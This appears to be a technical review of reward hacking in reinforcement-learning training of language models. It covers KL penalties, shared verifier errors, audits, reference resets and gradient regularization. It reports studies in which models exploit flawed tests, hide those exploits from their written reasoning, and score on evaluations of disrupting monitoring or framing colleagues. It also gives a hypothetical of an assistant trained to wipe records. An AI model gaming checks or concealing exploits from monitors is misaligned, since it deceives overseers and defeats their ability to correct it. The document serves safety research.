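The starting model gave the correct answer 44 percent of the time. Its hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged 0.128 across problems. Li and colleagues then trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds per condition.

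| | Hack fraction | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| After training, a different wrong answer on each problem | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After training, the same wrong answer on all 64 | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Under the equal-reward rule, every row would be 0.128. Instead, training suppressed errors that were accepted on only one problem but did not suppress an error that was accepted on all of them.

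The cause is that all the problems share one set of parameters, so a change that makes 37 more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. Suppose the model gives the answer 37 equally often on every problem, a fraction u of the problems accept it, and a fraction V of the model's answers currently pass on each problem. Training compares every answer with the average. Where the verifier accepts 37, that answer scores 1 − V above average, and where the verifier rejects it, it scores V below. If each change carries over equally to all the problems, the total push on 37 is proportional to

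u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes the error more common when the fraction of problems whose grader accepts it is larger than the pass rate. If graders accept the wrong answer 37 on half of the problems, training makes that answer more common when the pass rate is 47 percent and less common once the pass rate is above 50 percent. The general formula gives less weight to problems on which the model seldom gives the wrong answer. The formula covers only one of several effects of sharing, and the others are about as large, so it indicates a direction but not an exact threshold.

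Li and colleagues confirmed the role of sharing a network across problems by giving each problem its own copy. The number of problems with the same grader error then made almost no difference. Even when the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959.

The evidence that training amplifies hacks depends on the training settings. The average of 0.160 comes from ten runs that ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, is below the starting value. With a learning rate three times as high, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average. With GRPO it rose by 0.66. At the two highest learning rates, training amplified even errors that were accepted on only one problem. At every learning rate where training converged, errors shared by more problems were more common at the end.

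A KL penalty pulled the model back toward its starting hack fraction, which did harm here. When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 removed all the improvement in the hack fraction and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty.

The same reasoning applies to choosing which faults in a verifier to fix first. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers to every problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy, while removing all the specific ones led to 90.9 percent, even though both repairs fixed the same number of faults. At the higher learning rate, the accuracy gap was 38 points. The verifier's score stayed at 97 percent or above in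 each case, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the difference.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain the dispute, since the accepted errors in Zhang's tests are specific to each task, while the exploit that Khalifa and colleagues studied works on every problem. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely large models share such errors. It also fits Zhang's result imperfectly, because accepted errors there stayed flat instead of falling. In the multiplication experiment, the researchers planted the errors, and each was a single two-digit string, whereas a large model can repeat the same kind of error in many different words.

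### Penalty strengths in larger models

Experiments with larger models have found that the usual strengths of KL penalty don't reliably prevent exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a 14-billion-parameter AI judge as the automatic grader, setting β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. As measured by a stronger judge, reward hacking was similar at every setting, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding for learned reward models.

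*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the KL penalty on programming problems. It tried to reproduce the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues with two open models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The test environment had three deliberate weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. The instructions described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them.

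The researchers trained each model with the KL penalty weight, β, set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these values, though in one run the 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to do so and later stopped. In further runs with that model, which extended β to 0.1 and varied the wording of the hints, a weaker penalty led to faster and more consistent exploitation. The penalty therefore had some effect but did not prevent the behavior.

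The problems were so hard that the models could honestly solve fewer than 2 percent of them. On a problem that a model can't solve, every passing answer is an exploit, so the equal-reward rule offers no protection. If passing is worth 1 point and β is 0.02, the best policy can make a passing answer up to e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The same three weaknesses were also present on every problem, the condition under which Li and colleagues found amplification.

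The result is weaker evidence about a KL penalty applied exactly as the theory describes, because the researchers put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO implementations typically do. If they also used K3, GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence, the penalty restrained rare exploits much less than the theoretical one would.

A second experiment shows how much can depend on what the reference policy has learned. Golechha and colleagues trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, instead of giving them hints. After this training, the models used the exploits unprompted at a very low rate, whereas the original models never did. With reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

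The exploits led to some wider misalignment, but much less consistently than MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. Among the runs that varied the hints and the penalty, the three highest overall misalignment scores listed in the study's appendix were 8.6, 4.9 and 4.4 percent. The 8.6 and 4.4 percent scores came from runs with the same style of hint, the first without a penalty and the second with β = 0.1. The 4.9 percent score came from a run with another style of hint and no penalty. Most of the misalignment appeared in two tests, one on disrupting a monitoring system and one on framing a colleague. With the first style of hint, the monitoring score was 27 percent without the penalty and 10 percent with it, and the colleague score was 24 percent without it and 16 percent with it.

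These figures suggest that a KL penalty reduces the spread of bad behavior, but they come from single runs that the researchers chose for their high scores. In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo scored 4.0 percent without a penalty and 4.3 percent with β = 0.02.

### Exploits that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty may make this check less useful. Models trained with β = 0.02 more often wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then used an exploit, while models trained without the penalty were more likely to state what they were doing. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo used exploits at similar rates with and without the penalty, so the two runs differed mainly in how openly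 the model wrote about what it was doing.

In the appendix, the researchers explain that they do not claim the penalty was responsible, because they compared only a few runs and did not repeat them with more random seeds.

In June 2026 UK AISI published *Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up by the same three researchers that strengthens the case. They repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo with three random seeds, and reasoning was consistently less faithful in the runs with a penalty. They also trained Qwen-2.5-32B once with the penalty and once without. Its reasoning failed to match its behavior nearly 100 percent of the time with the penalty, compared with about 70 percent without it.

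The equal-reward rule suggests why. Two responses that use the same exploit earn the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so a KL penalty moves the odds between them toward the reference model's odds. Those odds usually favor the response that doesn't mention the exploit, because the reference model usually writes about solving the problem. If openly discussing the exploit adds 30 nats to a response's log-ratio, it increases the penalty by 0.6 points at β = 0.02, while passing the tests in this experiment earned 4 points. The model therefore gains by keeping the exploit and dropping the discussion, provided it can use the exploit without writing about it first.

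That condition seems to hold for simple exploits. The researchers tested three commercial models on environments with known weaknesses and found that the models could almost always identify the exploits without written reasoning. A reader of the first study tried one of the released models with its reasoning removed, and it still exploited the tests in all 20 attempts.

The follow-up tested two remedies. Applying the penalty only to the final code, not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 points when a second model judged the reasoning unfaithful made it almost entirely faithful. The researchers are unsure whether the second remedy is wise, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

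Neither remedy stops the exploitation itself, and models that openly described their exploits in their reasoning had a misalignment rate about three times as high as those that didn't. The researchers suggest that learning to cheat may change a model more deeply if it reasons about the cheating than if it has only memorized a trick. Another possibility is that misalignment is harder to detect in models whose reasoning is unfaithful. The experiments used the same three simple exploits throughout, so they don't show how often this would happen in commercial training, where useful exploits may take more planning.

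### What a penalty can guarantee

Moya and colleagues worked out what a KL penalty guarantees when the verifier is wrong. Suppose training starts from the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence. This quantity can never fall during training, so the divergence can't cost more than the gain in pass rate pays for:

KL(π‖ρ) ≤ (current pass rate − starting pass rate)/β

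The probability of an exploit can differ from its value under the reference policy by at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality, where KL is the divergence between the trained and reference policies. Exploits therefore stay rare if they are rare under the reference policy and the divergence is small.

The guarantee is very weak at the penalty strengths that developers commonly test. With a starting pass rate of 40 percent and β = 0.02, the divergence could reach 30 nats, which is too large for the guarantee to limit exploits at all. To ensure that exploits gain no more than 10 percentage points, the divergence would have to stay below 0.02 nats, which this argument guarantees only if β is at least 30. But if every problem started with a 40 percent pass rate, the best policy at β = 30 would raise it only to about 41 percent.

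Limiting how much exploits can grow is also a weaker aim than reducing them. Moya and colleagues asked whether any method could guarantee fewer exploits without reducing correct answers, using only the verifier's verdicts and the policy's own probabilities. They proved that none can. The argument goes as follows:

1. Divide the answers that pass into two groups, A and B. In one possible world, A is correct and B contains the exploits. In another, B is correct and A contains the exploits.
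2. The verifier gives every answer the same score in both worlds, and the reference policy is the same too.
3. Any method that uses only this information therefore trains the model in exactly the same way in both worlds.
4. If training makes B less common without reducing A, it succeeds in the first world. In the second world, it has reduced correct answers and kept the exploits.

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and its reference, so the proof applies however strong the penalty is. More data from the same verifier doesn't help either. A monitor with access only to the training record also can't reliably determine whether exploits exist, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

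The proof concerns a guarantee that must hold in every possible world, but designers can often rule some of those worlds out. For example, they may have good reason to think that trusted people seldom cheat on a task. If the reference policy imitates those people, how often it gives an answer is evidence about whether the answer is correct, and the two worlds are no longer equally plausible. The case for staying close to human behavior rests on such evidence, and it is weaker when the reference policy has itself learned to use exploits.

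Audits provide the missing information by checking whether an answer that the verifier accepted is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to lower the probability of the exploits that auditors find. They adjust this correction so that, at each moment, it doesn't change how fast the overall pass rate grows. Since passing answers are either correct or exploits, any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers. The full guarantee requires the audits to cover every exploit the model might use and the correction to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward.

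One test of this used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. The model started from examples of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were exploits and 40 percent failed the check. The table shows the results on test problems after 20 rounds of GRPO.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
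| Verifier, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| Verifier, with all accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, so nearly all of them were exploits. Auditing a quarter of the answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, which is encouraging because reliable audits are expensive.

Exploits were common from the start in this experiment, though, so the audits had many to find. If an exploit occurred once in a million accepted answers, auditing a quarter of 10,000 accepted answers would have only about a 0.25 percent chance of catching one. Once training had raised the rate to 1 percent, the same audit would find about 25. Audits can therefore correct an exploit as it spreads, but they are likely to miss its first few uses, so they are inadequate if a single use does lasting damage.

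## What does staying close cost, and do developers still do it?

A strong KL penalty can keep an exploit rare until an audit finds it, but it limits rare good behavior in the same way. With a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that the pass rate can therefore be at most e^(1/β) times the reference policy's.

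At β = 0.2, that factor is about 148. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time can rise to 97 percent, but one that solves it once in a thousand tries can only reach 13 percent. The constraint limits performance only a little where the reference policy is already competent, but a lot where it is weak. Lowering β to 0.1 lets the weaker model reach 96 percent, but it also lets rare exploits become more common.

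Behavior that the reference never shows keeps a probability of zero, however useful it would be. This matters most for tasks that require something people would not do, and Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach loses some superhuman performance for this reason.

### The cost in image generators

Image generators show the trade-off clearly, because researchers can train on one score and check the pictures with others. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. They rated the results with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

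| Training (2,000 steps) | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the model scored almost perfectly on the test but produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. With the penalty, the pictures kept their quality and variety, but the model scored 13 points lower. The penalty probably slowed training rather than limiting the achievable score, since the optimum at β = 0.01 would allow the odds of a correct picture to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

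The same researchers trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked them to draw ten, which the original model did correctly 1 percent of the time. Success rose to 28 percent without a penalty, 27 percent at β = 0.01 and only 9 percent at β = 0.04. The weaker penalty barely reduced the gain on this new task, while the stronger one removed most of it.

GARDO, the paper's own method, applies the penalty to only about a tenth of the pictures, those that the training score ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also rewards variety and periodically updates the reference. It recovers most of the lost quality, but its HPSv3 rating is still below the original model's. Two of the paper's other quality measures are less independent as tests because GARDO uses the same models to choose which pictures to penalize.

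Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, tested unusual image requests, such as a whale riding a bike. On the quarter of prompts that the original model handled worst, their method succeeded 78 percent of the time without a KL penalty and 56 percent with one. The two figures come from different evaluation procedures, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the penalty's effect. Success meant reaching a set value of the training reward, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. *iADD* notes that this reward may give a high score to cooked chicken beside a chessboard when the request is for a chicken playing chess. Some of the successes lost to the penalty may therefore have been exploits of the reward.

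*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model slowed training but typically gave better-looking pictures.

### Which developers still use a penalty

Many developers have dropped the penalty when training reasoning models on automatic checks, usually to let the model move further from its starting point. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 without it, and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with Olmo 3. The Chinese company Moonshot kept a penalty when training Kimi K2.

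DeepSeek chose a middle course between keeping the penalty and dropping it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results.

Developers sometimes drop the KL penalty for reasons unrelated to how much they trust the reward. The penalty normally requires a second model in memory to supply the reference probabilities. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, reports that its developers removed the penalty because they could not fit both models on their two graphics processors.

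Developers who keep a penalty may want it for stability rather than to preserve human-like behavior. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, and its error rate rose during training. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured their distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch, not from a human-like reference.

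A developer's statement that it uses a KL penalty is weak evidence that the finished model is close to an imitation of people, because the reference model may be updated during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training methods behind the Kimi models implicitly keep moving the reference to a recent version of the policy. It also cites DeepSeek's use of GRPO as an example of training with an updated reference.

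All these developers release their models' weights. Their choices don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do with their current models, and OpenAI's description of the penalty in InstructGPT dates from 2022.

### Moving the reference

ProRL, a 2025 training method for reasoning models, regularly resets the reference during training. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could grow to dominate the training objective and slow further learning.

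Their paper gives a theoretical reason to use resets. In one constructed example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training can still drive that response's probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then take exponentially long to raise it again. A fixed KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly perfect policy is too weak to keep the best response's probability from collapsing during training.

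With resets, the penalty can stay strong while small improvements add up. If each stage reaches its optimum, the shortfall from the best possible reward after k stages is at most

β · ln C / k

where C is the average number of tries the starting model needs to produce a best response. If C is 1,000 and β is 1, then 70 stages bring the shortfall below 0.1. Huang and colleagues proved related guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO whose stages only come close to their optimum.

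"Best" here means highest-scoring under the reward used in training. If an exploit scores highest, the same theorem guarantees that resets lead to it. Limiting each stage doesn't prevent this, because k stages at strength β have the same optimum as a single run at β/k.

Suppose the office assistant trains in stages at β = 0.2, and the faulty check gives 1 point for wiping the records and 0 for everything else. If every stage reaches its optimum, the results are:

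| Stages completed | Tasks in which it wipes the records | KL divergence from the previous stage | KL divergence from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 nats | 13.8 nats |

The divergences within the four stages add up to only about 2.7 nats, yet the final policy is 13.8 nats from where it started. A developer who logged only the divergence within each stage would miss most of the change. The problem is especially clear in GARDO, which resets the reference whenever the divergence passes a threshold, so the policy can keep moving away from the original. Developers could keep a copy of the original reference and measure the total divergence from it, which would take some extra computation.

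Resets can nevertheless improve the true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested them on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model standing in for human judges. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the judge rated 78 percent of summaries higher than the reference summaries with resets, up from 62 percent with a fixed penalty. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and a fourth lost half a point.

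The researchers traced the improvement to the late part of each stage. After a reset, the training gradient is large and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current summaries, so the next stage starts where the reward is more reliable. They found that this works only if training continues well after the reward stops rising.

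### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

This observation suggested a more direct method. The gradient shows how to change the model's parameters to raise the proxy reward, and its size shows how steeply the reward changes. Gradient regularization drops the reference policy and maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ · (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument for it has three steps:

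1. The penalty favors flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the proxy reward.
2. Near a flat maximum, similar responses tend to get similar proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy reward between two of them must be an error. Flat regions contain fewer such jumps.

For example, a wrong answer would be a sharp maximum if an AI judge gave it full marks because of some odd formatting, but low marks without that formatting.

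The software applies the penalty by calculating the gradient twice on the same responses, the second time after slightly shifting the parameters. In one test this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

The most informative experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One used an answer key, and the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that saw the correct answer but was easy to fool. Both rewards also gave points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

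| Grader | Model size | Before training | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer key | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the answer key, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and brought no benefit. With the AI judge, the larger model trained without a constraint ended up far worse than it started. The smaller one learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model, and gradient regularization worked even better.

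The comparison somewhat favors the new method, gradient regularization. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and report only one for the KL penalty. They also put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, where common ways of estimating it don't produce the intended penalty. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

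In a test on following general instructions, the researchers did tune each method. A 3-billion-parameter model won 59 percent of comparisons with gradient regularization, 53 percent with a KL penalty, 49 percent with resets and 44 percent with no constraint. For two smaller models, gradient regularization beat the next best method by less than 2 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the training preferences and also judged the final comparisons, so this test can't reveal errors in that model's judgment.

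Gradient regularization has a more basic weakness as a safety measure. The theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, and the researchers warn that the method could favor a maximum that is flat but wrong. Some serious exploits may be maxima of this type. For example, if a program makes a test suite report success, it passes however the rest of the code is written, so small changes to the policy would not reduce its reward. The method also does not limit how far the policy moves from human behavior.

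### When the constraint is worth its cost

The mathematics results support developers who drop the penalty on tasks graded with an answer key that is hard to cheat. They also show that dropping it is dangerous on tasks with weaker graders, and current training includes such tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for instance, describes using rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, but for general tasks it describes a reward model that follows written criteria.

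Developers have strong reasons to work on the reward instead. A better check can remove an exploit that a KL penalty would only make less common, and it doesn't hold the model near a weak reference. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because it found them vulnerable to reward hacking at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its model's gains to more varied and more checkable training tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm.

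People can also repair a flawed proxy reward during training. The method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learns a correction from people's comparisons of the trained policy with a reference policy. It is designed to leave the proxy's scores alone where they ranked a pair correctly. Where they ranked a pair wrongly, it favors lowering the score of the rejected behavior over raising the other's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. But like an audit, it can find an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it.

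Monitoring has the same limitation unless someone can stop the action in time. The constraint can also make monitoring harder, since UK AISI found evidence that a KL penalty on written reasoning makes models less open about their exploits.

The case for a constraint is therefore strongest for irreversible actions, where correcting the reward afterward doesn't help. But restoring the penalties that developers dropped would give little protection there, because at the usual strengths they allow rare harms to become common. A cap on how much more likely such actions can become would be more useful and could leave the rest of the policy free to improve. GARDO's results suggest that a selective constraint can keep most of the performance if something reliably identifies the cases that need it.
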